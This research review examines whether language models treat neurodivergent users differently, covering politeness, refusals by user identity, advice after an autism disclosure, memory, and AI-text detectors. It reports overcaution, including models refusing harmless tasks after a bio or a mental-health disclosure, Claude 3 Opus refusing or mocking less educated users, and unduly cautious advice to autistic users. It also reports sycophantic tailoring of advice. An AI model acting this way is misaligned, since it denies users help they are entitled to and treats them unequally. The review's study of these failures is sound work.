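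According to the study's abstract, polite prompts produced a gain of up to 11%. In the detailed results, this figure comes from the politeness of the earlier conversation, not the prompt itself. Llama 3 scored 0.639 after a polite conversation and 0.578 after an impolite one, a difference of 10.6%. Across all five models, the difference in English was a statistically significant 0.030. None of the earlier conversations was blunt without being rude, so it remains unknown whether twenty terse messages in a row would have any effect.

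The scores should be read with caution. Each is the average of eight automatic measures, including grammar, readability and similarity to the earlier conversation. None of them measures factual accuracy, and no person rated the answers. Some of the averages also appear to be wrong. For Gemini's answers to friendly English prompts with no earlier conversation, the eight measures average 0.556, but the paper lists 0.606. This difference of 0.050 is larger than the 0.030 effect of a polite conversation.

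### Length, information and cost

In the most direct test of leaving out courtesies, *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption*, Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath (2025) sampled opening messages that people had sent to ChatGPT. GPT-4 Turbo labeled each message as polite or not, and only 20.8% of the 15,961 messages they kept were polite. GPT-4 Turbo then rewrote each message in the opposite style, changing as little else as possible, so that "Can you please find me" became "Find me", and answered both versions.

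The versions without courtesies got answers about 14 tokens (words or parts of words) longer, a difference of about 3% given an average length of nearly 500 tokens. To compare quality, Alavi and colleagues had 401 people each give one answer a score out of 7. Answers to non-polite requests averaged 5.37 and answers to polite ones averaged 5.26, a difference that was not significant. The ratings covered only 20 pairs of requests and excluded technical, political and sensitive topics.

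Developers who build on these models pay by the token, so longer answers cost them more. Alavi and colleagues estimate that the extra 14 tokens could bring OpenAI up to $11 million a month. The estimate assumes that every request is non-polite and that the effect in GPT-4 Turbo holds for all of OpenAI's traffic.

Kumar and Dobariya found much larger differences in length, up to 44.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which averaged 2,195 tokens after the polite prefix and 1,222 after the neutral one. But the prefixes also differed in their instructions about effort and length, so the differences don't necessarily show a reaction to tone. The polite prefix included a request to evaluate the question "carefully", the neutral one included a request for a single letter, and the rude one included an instruction not to "give any extra text". *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* has the same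 problem. Rude prompts made one model use 120% more reasoning tokens than neutral ones, but the rude prompts also changed the instructions about how much to explain.

Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026), in *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, tested terse and impolite users separately. They first examined 30 conversations between people following a recipe and a chat assistant that a person was secretly operating. Sixteen of the 30 users were "hyper-efficient". They seldom thanked the assistant and often typed just "next". The researchers then had language models imitate five kinds of user in 18,000 conversations with three small models.

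Terse simulated users received the fewest facts per recipe step, fewer even than users who insulted the assistant. They got 8% to 15% fewer than polite and engaged users, depending on the model. The answers they received were also the shortest, at 30 to 43 words per step, but contained at least as many facts per word as the answers to polite users.

The terse style included asking fewer questions, which may explain this apparent penalty for bluntness, since the researchers counted all the facts given during a step. Somebody who types "next" instead of asking about the sauce will be told less about the sauce. Alavi and colleagues kept the request the same and found no such loss. Elsweiler and colleagues also caution that more facts do not necessarily make an answer more useful. Still, they make a reasonable case for checking whether assistants give similar amounts of help to users with different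 styles, so that nobody has to be polite to get information.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares the answers that neurodivergent and neurotypical people get to their own messages. Some of the people whose requests Alavi and colleagues used must have been neurodivergent, but nobody knows which. The experiments also focus on courtesy and hostility, and leave out other habits an assistant might misread, such as asking the same question three times to confirm its meaning, adding a lot of detail or going off topic. Most of the topics are neutral, although a curt tone seems most likely to cause trouble when the subject is a medicine or a conflict at work. The text models tested are several generations old, and many were small even when new.

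*Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the missing study, but it tests how models imitate autistic writing, not how they answer it. Models rewrote Reddit sentences in the voice of an autistic person and in the voice of a neurotypical person. The "autistic" versions kept slightly fewer of the original words, and one model often returned nothing for them. The sentences come from a collection built to study hostile language about autistic people, so some of their writers may not be autistic.

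A direct test would start with groups of autistic people, people with ADHD, people with both and neurotypical people, matched for age, education, first language and experience with AI. Everyone would get the same situations: a headache and a packet of tablets, a disputed bill, and a spreadsheet that gives the wrong total. Pictures and tables would present the facts wherever possible, so that participants could not copy the researchers' wording. They would type what they would normally send, without knowing that the study was about style.

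The researchers would send every message to several current assistants, more than once and with the usual system prompts in place. Each participant would then read an answer and reply to it, because some misunderstandings only appear in the second or third message. An editor would also write a second version of each opening message, keeping the facts and request but adding or removing courtesies. Without this version, the experiment could not separate style from content, since an autistic writer might get a better answer because they supplied more detail, or a worse one because they left out something that seemed obvious.

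The researchers would first remove phrases from the answers that gave away the original wording. Raters from all the groups would then score the answers without seeing the messages or knowing who wrote them. They would see the situation and a plain statement of what the writer wanted, including any limit such as "number only". They would judge whether the answer was correct and complete, respected the limit, and contained unnecessary warnings or remarks about the writer's feelings. The writers would separately say whether they got what they needed, because a rater might like an answer that the writer found exhausting.

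The number of writers matters more than the number of messages, because one person's messages tend to resemble each other. By the standard formula, a study needs about 175 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. The researchers should also decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter. Otherwise, finding no significant difference could mean either that the assistants treat the groups alike or that the study was too small to tell.

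If autistic writers got worse answers and adding courtesies closed the gap, the assistant's reaction to style would be the likely cause. If the gap remained, researchers would need to examine the messages' content and other features of their style. If there was no gap, bluntness would be a much weaker explanation for bad answers, though filters outside the model might still misjudge the same messages.

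## Experiments on refusals: does the user's identity change what is refused?

Disclosing personal background can disadvantage a user more than bluntness alone, which seems to do little harm. In several experiments, adding a line about the user's background changed how often a model refused the same request, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. None of these experiments tested autism or ADHD. The closest one added "I have a mental health condition" to a short self-description, and three Claude models then refused more harmless tasks.

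### How a refusal audit works

In a refusal audit, researchers send the same request with different descriptions of the user and count the refusals, which are called *false refusals* when the request is harmless. For example, they might send the question about paracetamol on its own, then after "I am a teacher", then after "I am an autistic teacher", and do the same with hundreds of other requests. If "autistic teacher" got more refusals than "teacher", the word "autistic" would be the likely cause. Comparing "autistic teacher" with the bare question could not show this, because any self-description might increase refusals.

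The simplest way to count refusals is to search the answers for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", but this misses polite evasions. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, give the example of a user who asks how people cheat on tests and is advised to study hard instead. They therefore had a second model, GPT-4o, judge whether each answer did what the user wanted. Teenage users got the fewest stock refusals because the tested model tended to change the subject instead, so a keyword count would have made it look lenient towards them.

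Judging models make mistakes too. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, compared two judges from different model families. The judges' estimates of how often each model refused harmless prompts had a correlation of 0.990, but their estimates of how often each model complied with harmful prompts had a correlation of only 0.356. Judges therefore seem fairly dependable for counting false refusals, although two judges can make the same mistakes.

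### Two audits from 2024

Li and colleagues sent more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5, which was then the free model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT wrote the users' introductions, five for each identity. The requests were for political arguments or restricted information. The researchers kept only those that GPT-3.5 refused for some users but not for others, so the refusal rates are much higher than an ordinary user would have seen.

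GPT-3.5 was more likely to withhold restricted information from younger, female and Asian-American users. It refused these requests 5 percentage points more often for fans of the Los Angeles Chargers, an American football team, than for fans of the Philadelphia Eagles. The user's politics had a larger effect. GPT-3.5 refused 76% of requests for conservative arguments when the user was liberal and 44% when the user was conservative. For liberal arguments, it refused 40% of requests from liberal users and 68% from conservative users. It also tended to treat fans of teams with conservative supporters like declared conservatives, which suggests that it inferred users' politics from other details.

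The results for age, gender and ethnicity are less secure than those for politics. When Li and colleagues compared two sets of introductions for the same ethnic group, refusals of requests for restricted information differed significantly between the sets. Some of the apparent effect of identity on these refusals may therefore come from incidental details in five invented biographies.

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put user bios before 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. They counted a refusal whenever the model chose no answer. The percentages of refusals were:

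| User's bio | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.61 | 0.19 | 1.95 |
| American, highly educated | 3.32 | 0.05 | 1.16 |
| American, less educated | 3.01 | 0.02 | 1.55 |
| Foreign, highly educated | 3.77 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.90 | 0.03 | 1.83 |

Only Claude 3 Opus refused noticeably more often, and only when the user was both foreign and less educated. GPT-4 refused slightly less often when given any user bio than when given none.

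One bio described a man from a Russian village who liked fishing and repairing old cars. Claude then declined to answer a question about the timing of ovulation, partly on the grounds that it had nothing to do with fishing, cars or village life. Poole-Dayan and colleagues checked refusals by hand and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's responses to less educated users, compared with under 1% for highly educated users.

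Some of the quoted replies suggest a different problem. In one, Claude wrote that "this ol' boy's expertise lies more in automotive repair", as if it were the user. Claude may have taken the bio as a character to play, and a model playing somebody with little schooling will fail to answer science questions. The caricature is insulting, but it differs from deciding that a user should not have the information.

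Refusal counts also don't show whether the answers given are worse. Llama 3 refused fewer than 2% of questions regardless of the bio. Yet in one experiment, its accuracy on the science questions fell from 88.7% without a bio to between 66% and 77% with four bios, two of which described highly educated people.

### Whose identity is in the prompt?

An identity can appear in a prompt in three ways. "You are an autistic person" gives the model a persona, "I am autistic" describes the user, and "Why do autistic people find offices tiring?" mentions a group in the request. Only the second kind of prompt directly tests whether a model treats users differently, but studies of all three often appear together as evidence of bias in refusals.

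Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) gave personas to seven models in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*. They quote an example from earlier research in which a model declined a task because "as a physically-disabled person, I am unable to perform mathematical calculations". The refusal reveals a stereotype, but the model might still help a disabled user with a calculation.

Their own results show how much a label's wording can matter. One model, Gemma 7B, refused 28.73% of prompts as a "black person" and 3.00% as an "african american person". An audit of autism would need to test both "autistic person" and "person with autism", whichever term autistic people prefer, because a result for one might not hold for the other.

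Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, measured how much the persona affects refusals compared with other factors. They tested 16 models with 15 personas, three tasks and nine prompt wordings. They asked the models how a certain person would classify a text, for example whether a Black person would call it offensive, so the persona described neither the model nor the user. A model that refuses may be declining to guess what a whole group thinks, which some people would consider the right response.

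When prompts included a persona, the models refused an average of 14.68% of those about offensiveness, 5.64% of those about politeness and 1.37% of those about the logical relation between two sentences. Two old models, Llama 2 7B and 13B, raised the offensiveness average by refusing 76.54% and 87.36%. Without them, it would be about 5.1%. Llama 2 13B also refused about 75% of offensiveness prompts that had no persona.

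Other models refused almost only when given a persona. On the offensiveness task, Qwen1.5-32B refused 17.27% of prompts with a persona and none without, and Gemma2-9B refused 13.18% with a persona and almost none without. Across all the results, though, the choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier research probably overestimated the effect of personas.

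Wording may matter more in ordinary chats than its last-place ranking suggests. Nearly all the refusals from Qwen1.5-32B and Gemma2-9B on the offensiveness task came from prompts that let the model explain its answer, rather than prompts that required a bare label. Most conversations with an assistant are similarly open-ended.

The 15 personas included a "physically-disabled person" and an "able-bodied person". The study's estimates imply that, with model, task and wording held constant, the odds of refusal (refusals divided by other answers) were about 2.2 times as high for the disabled persona as for the able-bodied one. Compared with the same able-bodied persona, the odds were about 15 times as high for a "Black person" and about 10 times as high for a "White person". The high figure for "White person" suggests that the models reacted to any mention of race, not only to disadvantaged groups.

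### Identity words in harmless requests

Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 models that anyone can download and collected more than seven million responses. In one example, the user wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, and Llama 3 8B replied that it could not give a response that might seem discriminatory. The message contained no harmful request, so the mention of being Jewish probably triggered the refusal.

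Llama 3.1 8B refused harmless prompts most often when they were about Jewish people (16.32%) or Latino people (11.52%), and less often when they were about mental or physical disability. The prompts also differ in content beyond the group they mention, which may explain part of the variation.

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by changing only the group named in each of 800 templates. But their requests were hateful, so a refusal protected the group instead of denying a user legitimate help. Models generally refused more often when the target was Mexican, Jewish or transgender people, and less often when it was Americans, Taoists or men. The targets included no disabled group.

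Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that models protect disabled people less well against hateful prompts. Their figures support this mainly for one model, Airavata, which complied with 8.99% of toxic prompts about mental disability. DeepSeek-R1-7B, by contrast, complied least often with toxic prompts about mental and physical disability.

An autistic user might well ask, "Why do people think autistic people are rude?" A model could misclassify this as a request for stereotypes, and nobody appears to have measured how often that happens.

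### Bios and a mental health disclosure

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared stating an identity with writing in a dialect associated with it. They asked two models to complete 2,219 sentence fragments about politics, religion, race and gender. Qwen3-VL-8B refused none of them. With Gemma 3 12B, a bio containing "Black" raised the chance of refusal by 7.5 percentage points compared with one containing "White", and "Singaporean" lowered it by 1.8 points. Refusals nearly disappeared when the instruction was in African American English or Singapore English and stated no identity.

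Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", but the bios seem to have caused most of the refusals, and the dialect seems to have prevented few. About 98% of the refusals were soft ones, such as asking for the full prompt, which is a fair reaction to a sentence fragment. The Black bio led to 630 soft refusals, and the White and Singaporean bios led to about 850 combined. Without a bio, African American English led to 116 and standard English to 95.

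A bio also had a large effect in the study closest to neurodivergence. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, gave models 176 tasks that required several steps and the use of tools, each in a harmful and a harmless version. Some prompts had no bio. Others began with a bland one about a project coordinator who likes reading and films, with or without the added sentence "I have a mental health condition." The Claude models refused these percentages of the harmless tasks:

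| Model | No bio | Bland bio | Bland bio and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8 | 38.1 | 46.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3 | 27.8 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4 | 13.1 | 15.9 |

The bland bio made more difference than the disclosure for Opus and Haiku. The disclosure led Opus to refuse another 14 of the 176 tasks. Yildirim describes the effects of disclosure as modest, and not all remained statistically reliable after correcting for the number of comparisons.

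The disclosure also tended to reduce how much of the harmful tasks the models completed, so it seems to have made them more cautious in general. A company could defend some extra caution when, for instance, the next question is about medicines, but it is harder to defend when the task is harmless.

Autism and ADHD are developmental conditions, and a model may have quite different associations with them than with an unnamed mental health condition. Yildirim's three versions of the prompt also cannot show whether the model reacted to mental health in particular or would have reacted to any health problem.

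### What the studies tested

| Study | Whose identity varied | Disability included |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The user's | None |
| Poole-Dayan and colleagues | The user's | None |
| Haq and Saldías | The user's | None |
| Yildirim | The user's | Unnamed mental health condition |
| Luz de Araujo and Roth | The model's | Several health categories, including "mental disorders" and "neurological disorders" |
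| Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues | An imagined rater's | Physical disability |
| Khorramrouz and Levy | The people mentioned | None |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | The people mentioned | Mental and physical disability |

No list names autism, ADHD or dyslexia. The broad categories used by Luz de Araujo and Roth might cover some of these conditions, but the refusal results they highlight concern other groups, such as races, sexualities and political figures. NDBench, a benchmark for neurodivergent users, includes a refusal score, but the score is too unreliable to show whether being neurodivergent changes what is refused.

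### Do the results carry over to neurodivergent users?

A user's diagnosis probably sometimes changes what a model refuses, since even their football team can. Claude 3 Opus sometimes refused because a subject seemed beyond the user's experience. A model that portrays autistic people as easily overwhelmed, as GPT-4o-mini did in the simulated group project, might make a similar assumption about what an autistic user can handle. Users who mention being autistic to get clearer answers are also adding a self-description, and even bland self-descriptions raised refusals in several models. An assistant with a memory could carry the effect into later conversations.

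The direction of the effect is much harder to predict. Some identities lowered refusals, and GPT-4 hardly reacted to the bios that affected Claude. A model might take little schooling or weak English as a sign that a user will not understand an answer, but autism implies neither. Models may associate autism with technical expertise, which could make them refuse less. Some of the bios for non-native speakers were in broken English, so Claude may have reacted partly to the writing. That reaction may not extend to autistic people, who share no comparable dialect.

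The models' age is a weaker reason for doubt. In Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues' tests, later Llama and Qwen models refused far less than early ones, but Gemma 2 refused more than the first Gemma models. The Claude models Yildirim tested were much newer than any of these and still refused many harmless tasks.

The results for education and language therefore justify testing neurodivergent identities, but they cannot be used to estimate the effect of those identities. Mentioning an autism diagnosis might change what a model refuses, but these results do not show that it will lead to more refusals. There is even less reason to expect an effect on users who never mention a diagnosis, because most of the differences came from stated identities, and curt messages are too common to reveal that a user is neurodivergent.

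A direct audit would be fairly cheap. Researchers could ask a model harmless questions about medicines, work and relationships, and compare its responses when the user discloses autism or ADHD in several wordings, gives a bland bio, or discloses an unrelated condition such as asthma. They should count evasions as well as open refusals, and also compare the answers the model does give, because a disclosure can change advice without causing a refusal. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026) examines such changes for autism.

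## Experiments on disclosure: how advice changes when a user says they are autistic

A model can answer every request and still treat users unequally if its advice changes when they disclose a diagnosis. In a large experiment, six models were more likely to advise users to turn down invitations and stick with what they knew if the users said they were autistic. Most of the models were also more likely to advise these users against going on a date. Autistic people who saw the results disagreed about whether such advice was considerate or insulting.

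### Turning stereotypes into dilemmas

Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, started from 12 stereotypes about autistic people documented in earlier research. Some are insulting, such as being dangerous or unemotional, and others are flattering, such as being creative or honest. For each stereotype, the researchers wrote a dilemma with two reasonable options. In the dilemma for introversion, a user who has had a draining day asks whether to decline drinks with coworkers and rest, or join them and bond with the team. In the one for obsessiveness, the user asks whether to suggest a favourite film they have seen ten times or try a friend's choice.

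Six models each wrote 20 variations of every dilemma, which gave 120 scenarios per stereotype. The same models then gave advice on each scenario when the user stated the stereotypical trait, stated its opposite, said they were autistic, or said nothing about themselves. Ten answers per scenario in each of these four conditions produced about 345,000 answers. Each trait had five wordings, as did the statement about being autistic, so that no result would depend on a single phrase.

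The first two conditions checked whether each trait affected the advice in its scenario. If a model gives introverted and extroverted users the same advice about drinks, its advice can't show whether it assumes autistic users are introverted. Stating the trait instead of its opposite significantly shifted the advice in 64 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. Four of the eight failures involved the stereotype "mean", which the researchers tested by asking whether to point out a small mistake in a coworker's presentation.

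Disclosing autism significantly shifted the advice in 36 of the 72 combinations. Chance alone would produce about four.

### Invitations, films, dates and arguments

Wohn and colleagues measured the size of each shift with a formula:

gap = |P1 − P2| / max(P1, P2)

P1 and P2 are the shares of answers that recommend a given option with and without disclosure. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining the invitation in 892 of 1,200 answers when the user disclosed autism (about 74%), and in 186 of 1,200 when the user did not (15.5%). The gap is therefore

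|0.743 − 0.155| / 0.743 = 0.79

A gap of 0 means that disclosure made no difference, and a gap of 1 means that the model recommended the option in only one of the two conditions. The result depends on which option one counts. For joining the coworkers, Claude's shares were 25.7% and 84.5%, so the gap is 0.70. The formula also gives a change from 5% to 10% the same score as a change from 50% to 100%. Plain percentages avoid both problems. These are the shares of answers that recommended the more cautious option, without and then with disclosure:

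| Model | Decline the invitation | Stick with the favourite | Skip the date | Avoid confrontation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 16 → 74 | 62 → 93 | 39 → 57 | 35 → 48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37 → 77 | 59 → 94 | 29 → 46 | 45 → 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40 → 74 | 64 → 95 | 29 → 33 | 39 → 44 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40 → 84 | 24 → 79 | 49 → 69 | 32 → 36 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 44 → 75 | 23 → 60 | 33 → 40 | 34 → 44 |
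| DeepSeek V3 | 34 → 61 | 20 → 73 | 24 → 30 | 33 → 43 |

Disclosing autism changed the models' advice by very large amounts on invitations and on trying something new. On average, it made the models 2.4 times as likely to advise declining an invitation. The changes were smaller for dating and confrontation, and were not significant for Gemini on dating or GPT-4o-mini on confrontation. *Disclosing autism to AI chatbots prompts overly cautious, stereotypical advice* (Petrova, 2026), a news report on the study, states that one model advised autistic users to avoid romance nearly 70% of the time. That model appears to be Llama, which gave the same advice to 49% of users who disclosed nothing.

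Other stereotypes had little or no effect. Disclosure did not significantly change any model's advice on whether to give up on a hard problem at work, and it hardly affected advice about honesty or correcting a coworker. Gemini recommended comforting a friend after a break-up, instead of suggesting a therapist, in 776 answers with disclosure and 778 without it, even though poor social skills were the trait students most often attributed to autistic people in one of the studies Wohn and colleagues drew on.

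Although the largest changes were toward caution, some advice became bolder when users disclosed that they were autistic. GPT-4o-mini told users to push for an unusual idea in a group project in 70% of answers without disclosure and 82% with it. Advice to demand that a coworker stop an annoying habit rose from 71% to 80%. Wohn and colleagues suggest that sycophancy plays a part, with models tailoring their advice to what an autistic person would supposedly like to hear.

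### How much stereotypes explain

In five of the six models, advice about invitations changed more when users called themselves autistic than when they called themselves introverted, shy, antisocial or something similar. Claude advised declining in 74% of answers to autistic users, compared with 56% for the other group. All six models were also more likely to recommend the familiar choice to autistic users than to users who called themselves obsessive, inflexible or the like. The models seem to associate autism with reasons for staying at home or avoiding novelty beyond these traits, perhaps exhaustion or a need for routine.

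The results on confrontation fit poorly with the stereotype that autistic people are dangerous, which Wohn and colleagues list among those that most models applied to autistic users. DeepSeek recommended confronting somebody more often when the user claimed to be dangerous or intimidating than when the user claimed to be calm, but disclosing autism made it recommend confrontation less often. GPT-4o-mini and Llama also gave bolder advice to "dangerous" users than to calm ones. These results suggest a different stereotype, perhaps that autistic people cope badly with conflict.

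The researchers also checked whether each stereotypical trait changed the advice most in the same scenarios as autism did. Some traits did, with correlations of 0.77 for creativity in GPT-4o-mini and 0.60 for obsessiveness in Gemini. But the averages across all 12 stereotypes ranged from 0.01 for Qwen to 0.33 for DeepSeek. Wohn and colleagues conclude that stereotypes explain only part of the effect of disclosure. This is probably right, although the correlations may understate the connection. Each scenario had only ten answers per condition, so the measured change in advice is noisy, and noise pulls correlations towards zero.

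Research on *word embeddings* offers an earlier view of the same stereotypes. An embedding represents a word or sentence as a list of numbers, arranged so that expressions used in similar contexts get similar lists. The standard test for bias gives each word w a score:

s(w) = average similarity of w to set A − average similarity of w to set B

Set A might contain words about danger and set B words about safety. If words about autism score higher than comparison words, the embedding associates autism with danger.

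In *Prevalence of bias against neurodivergence-related terms in artificial intelligence language models*, Brandsen, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2024) applied this test to 11 encoders, the programs that produce embeddings. They found generally strong associations between neurodivergence and negative concepts. Words about autism had a negative association with honesty, which many people regard as an autistic strength. In a separate test on whole sentences, "I have autism" had stronger negative associations than "I am a bank robber". According to *Artificial Intelligence in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, a systematic review, bias was especially high in the tests for slurs, violence and obsessiveness.

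These associations predict advice only loosely. Obsessiveness is prominent in both studies, but the negative association with honesty has no clear parallel in the advice. The link with violence would not lead anyone to expect models to steer autistic users away from arguments. Most of the encoders were also small programs for comparing sentences and were not trained to give advice. Embeddings can show that a stereotype is present in the text a model learned from, but measuring how it affects the model's advice requires an audit of its answers.

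### How autistic adults judged the advice

Wohn and colleagues showed some of the results to 11 formally diagnosed autistic adults in the United States, aged 22 to 65. The interviewer, Caleb Wohn, told them he is also autistic. Each participant saw three charts of how disclosure had changed the models' decisions, each with a model's explanation. They then compared three pairs of free-form answers. The two answers in each pair were to the same question, one with disclosure and one without.

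People who liked the cautious advice were mostly thinking about exhaustion. One was glad that the models would not push them into something that could end in burnout. Another felt the advice confirmed their own judgement. Several also preferred the style of the answers given after disclosure, which they found more specific and easier to act on.

The critics focused on what a person might miss by following cautious advice. One was furious that a model had discouraged a user from asking somebody out, because such advice could do real damage. Another said of the cautious answers, "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." A third noticed that models praised neurotypical users for standing out but urged autistic users to blend in, in effect advising them to mask. The study's title comes from this participant's reaction to an especially cold answer, which seemed to treat the user like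 Spock, the unemotional alien in *Star Trek*.

The same person could find the advice helpful in one situation and patronising in another. Most participants, including some of the harshest critics, said they would still disclose their autism when asking for personal advice. Some would rather describe the relevant traits or needs than name the diagnosis.

Eleven participants are too few to show how common each view is. The researchers also chose the examples. Two of the most critical participants never used language models, so their reactions may differ from those of regular users.

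The models' explanations also influenced participants' verdicts. One participant assumed from a chart that the reasoning was condescending, but judged it less harshly after reading that the model had considered the user's comfort. However, each model was instructed to state its decision before its rationale, so the text that reassured this participant was written after the choice and may not describe what produced it. Petrova quotes Wohn's related worry that the answers look clean and professional and sound right even when systematic biases shape them.

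### When a different answer is justified

A model that completely ignored a disclosure would give poor advice, since people seldom mention autism when asking for advice unless they expect it to matter. Petrova quotes Eugenia Rho, who supervised the study, as saying that one user's bias could be another user's personalisation. This is true of many answers, but some changes can still be criticised.

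Some differences in advice between users are plainly reasonable. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) presented mental health cases to 41 models as if the person asking were a clinician, a caregiver or the patient. The models recommended consulting a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers but in 66% of answers to clinicians. Clinicians are already professionals, so the recommendation is less useful to them.

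Other differences are plainly bad. Wohn and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a user who had not complained about anything wrote "I'm an autistic dad" and the model replied "I'm sorry to hear that."

The advice on invitations is partly defensible. Autistic people are more likely to find a noisy bar after work exhausting, so a model has some reason to raise the possibility, but it can't tell from the disclosure whether this user would rather have company or rest. The advice on dating is harder to defend. Wohn and colleagues cite research that found that autistic people have similar levels of romantic interest to non-autistic people but fewer opportunities. When a model responds to a disclosure by recommending a night at home, a user who follows the advice misses another opportunity.

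When a user says they are autistic, a sensible rule would be for the model to add considerations before changing its advice. It could mention noise and recovery time, or suggest meeting somewhere quiet, and let the user weigh these. This would also help users who might otherwise be talked out of an evening they would have enjoyed. They cannot easily correct that mistake because they may never find out about it, whereas they will know by the next morning if the model pushed them into a bad evening.

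The advice given without disclosure is not necessarily correct, though. Claude told tired users who disclosed nothing to go out in 85% of its answers, while Qwen did so in 56%. The researchers deliberately wrote dilemmas with no right answer, so their audit can measure how much advice changes but not whether it gets worse. They call for many ratings by autistic and neurotypical people to assess its quality. Such ratings might show that many neurotypical users would also like more permission to stay at home.

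### What the forced choice leaves out

The models had to choose A or B. This made 345,000 answers easy to count, but it removed the compromises and follow-up questions that good advice often contains. A good friend who heard the question about drinks, for example, might suggest going for an hour or ask whether the user likes these coworkers. The forced choice may also exaggerate the differences, because a slight change in how a model weighs two options can flip its choice even when two free-form answers would have been similar. Interview participants often judged the free-form answers more kindly than the charts.

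The requests were also artificial because models wrote the scenarios and the disclosure was a bare statement at the start. A real user might explain that they love their colleagues but cannot stand loud music, which would give the model specific information to use instead of a stereotype. It is unknown whether models would then rely less on the label.

The audit also had no unrelated label for comparison, so any mention of a disability or health condition might produce some of the added caution. In a small follow-up to the tests of mental health disclosure, Yildirim compared it with disclosure of chronic illness and physical disability. On harmless tasks, DeepSeek 3.2 scored 3.7 percentage points lower after a mental health disclosure than after a chronic illness disclosure. On harmful tasks, no model showed a significant difference among the three disclosures.

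These weaknesses matter most for the small effects, especially because the significance tests, like those in the simulated group project, treat related answers as independent. These problems are unlikely to account for a jump from 16% to 74%.

### Newer models and remembered disclosures

All six models are old as of late 2026, and several were small, cheap versions when they were released. One of them, GPT-4o-mini, is also the model that portrayed autistic students as dependent in the simulation by Park and colleagues. Nobody appears to have tested current models on the same dilemmas, so the percentages may not reflect what Claude or ChatGPT would advise today.

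The closest thing to a retest is NDBench, a benchmark of how models adapt to neurodivergent users. In *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, Gupta and Buryi (2026) gave 24 requests to a GPT-5 chat model and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The system prompt was empty, contained a profile of a neurodivergent user, or contained the profile and instructions on how to adapt. The four profiles covered autism, ADHD, dyslexia, and autism combined with ADHD. Some requests invited bad advice by asking how the user could force themselves to be more "normal".

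The profile alone changed the style of the answers. Words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" fell from about two per answer to fewer than 0.5, and answers gained an average of 1.6 headings. However, the profiles also stated preferences about format, detail and tone, so the models may have been following those preferences rather than reacting to the diagnosis.

Disclosing a user's neurodivergence to these newer models hardly changed their advice about masking. Two judging models scored how strongly each answer encouraged the user to act neurotypical, on a scale from 0 to 4. Claude averaged 0.56 without a profile and 0.58 with one, and GPT-5 averaged 0.78 and 0.76. The scores fell clearly only when the system prompt also told the models not to recommend masking.

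This is weak evidence about whether they would still tell autistic users to stay at home, because NDBench did not include the dilemmas and each model answered each combination of request, profile and condition only once. Gupta and Buryi also tried to score stereotyping and infantilisation, the faults that Wohn and colleagues' participants complained about most, but the two judging models agreed so poorly on both that the scores are unusable. Counting choices between A and B is crude, but the result does not depend on a second model's judgement of what is condescending.

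Current assistants can also retain a disclosure after the conversation ends. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults about assistants with memory. Two had attention-related disabilities, and one was autistic or otherwise neurodivergent. Participants valued not having to repeat themselves, but information about their disabilities also appeared in conversations where it did not belong. Taheri and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,050 stored memories from 80 ChatGPT users. The system had created 96% of the memories without being asked, and it had stored health information about 35% of the users.

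When an assistant stores details from earlier conversations, users can't easily tell how its advice would differ if they hadn't disclosed their autism. Someone who mentioned autism to get plainer instructions for a tax form might ask about going on a date months later and get more cautious advice, with nothing in the new conversation to explain why. No experiment has yet tested whether a remembered diagnosis changes advice as much as one stated in the same message as the question.

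## Tests of text classifiers: AI-writing detectors and moderation filters

A classifier can misjudge people who have never disclosed a diagnosis or even used an assistant. Autistic students and academics have complained that AI-text detectors mistake their writing for a machine's. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) gives them some support, finding that a detector from 2019 flagged 1.7% of posts from autism forums and 1.2% of other posts. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of current detectors.

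### What a detector measures

Detectors usually give a text a score and flag it when the score passes a threshold. Some score how predictable the words are. A language model can estimate the probability of each word given the words before it, and *perplexity* summarises these estimates for a text of N words:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(word | earlier words))

If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Language models tend to produce probable words, so these detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of machine writing.

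*Burstiness* is how much the sentences in a text vary. Chambers and Kelley calculate it as the standard deviation of the sentence lengths divided by their mean. Four sentences of 5, 25, 9 and 21 words have a burstiness of 0.55, while four of 14, 16, 15 and 15 words have a burstiness of 0.05. Low burstiness also counts as a sign that a machine wrote the text.

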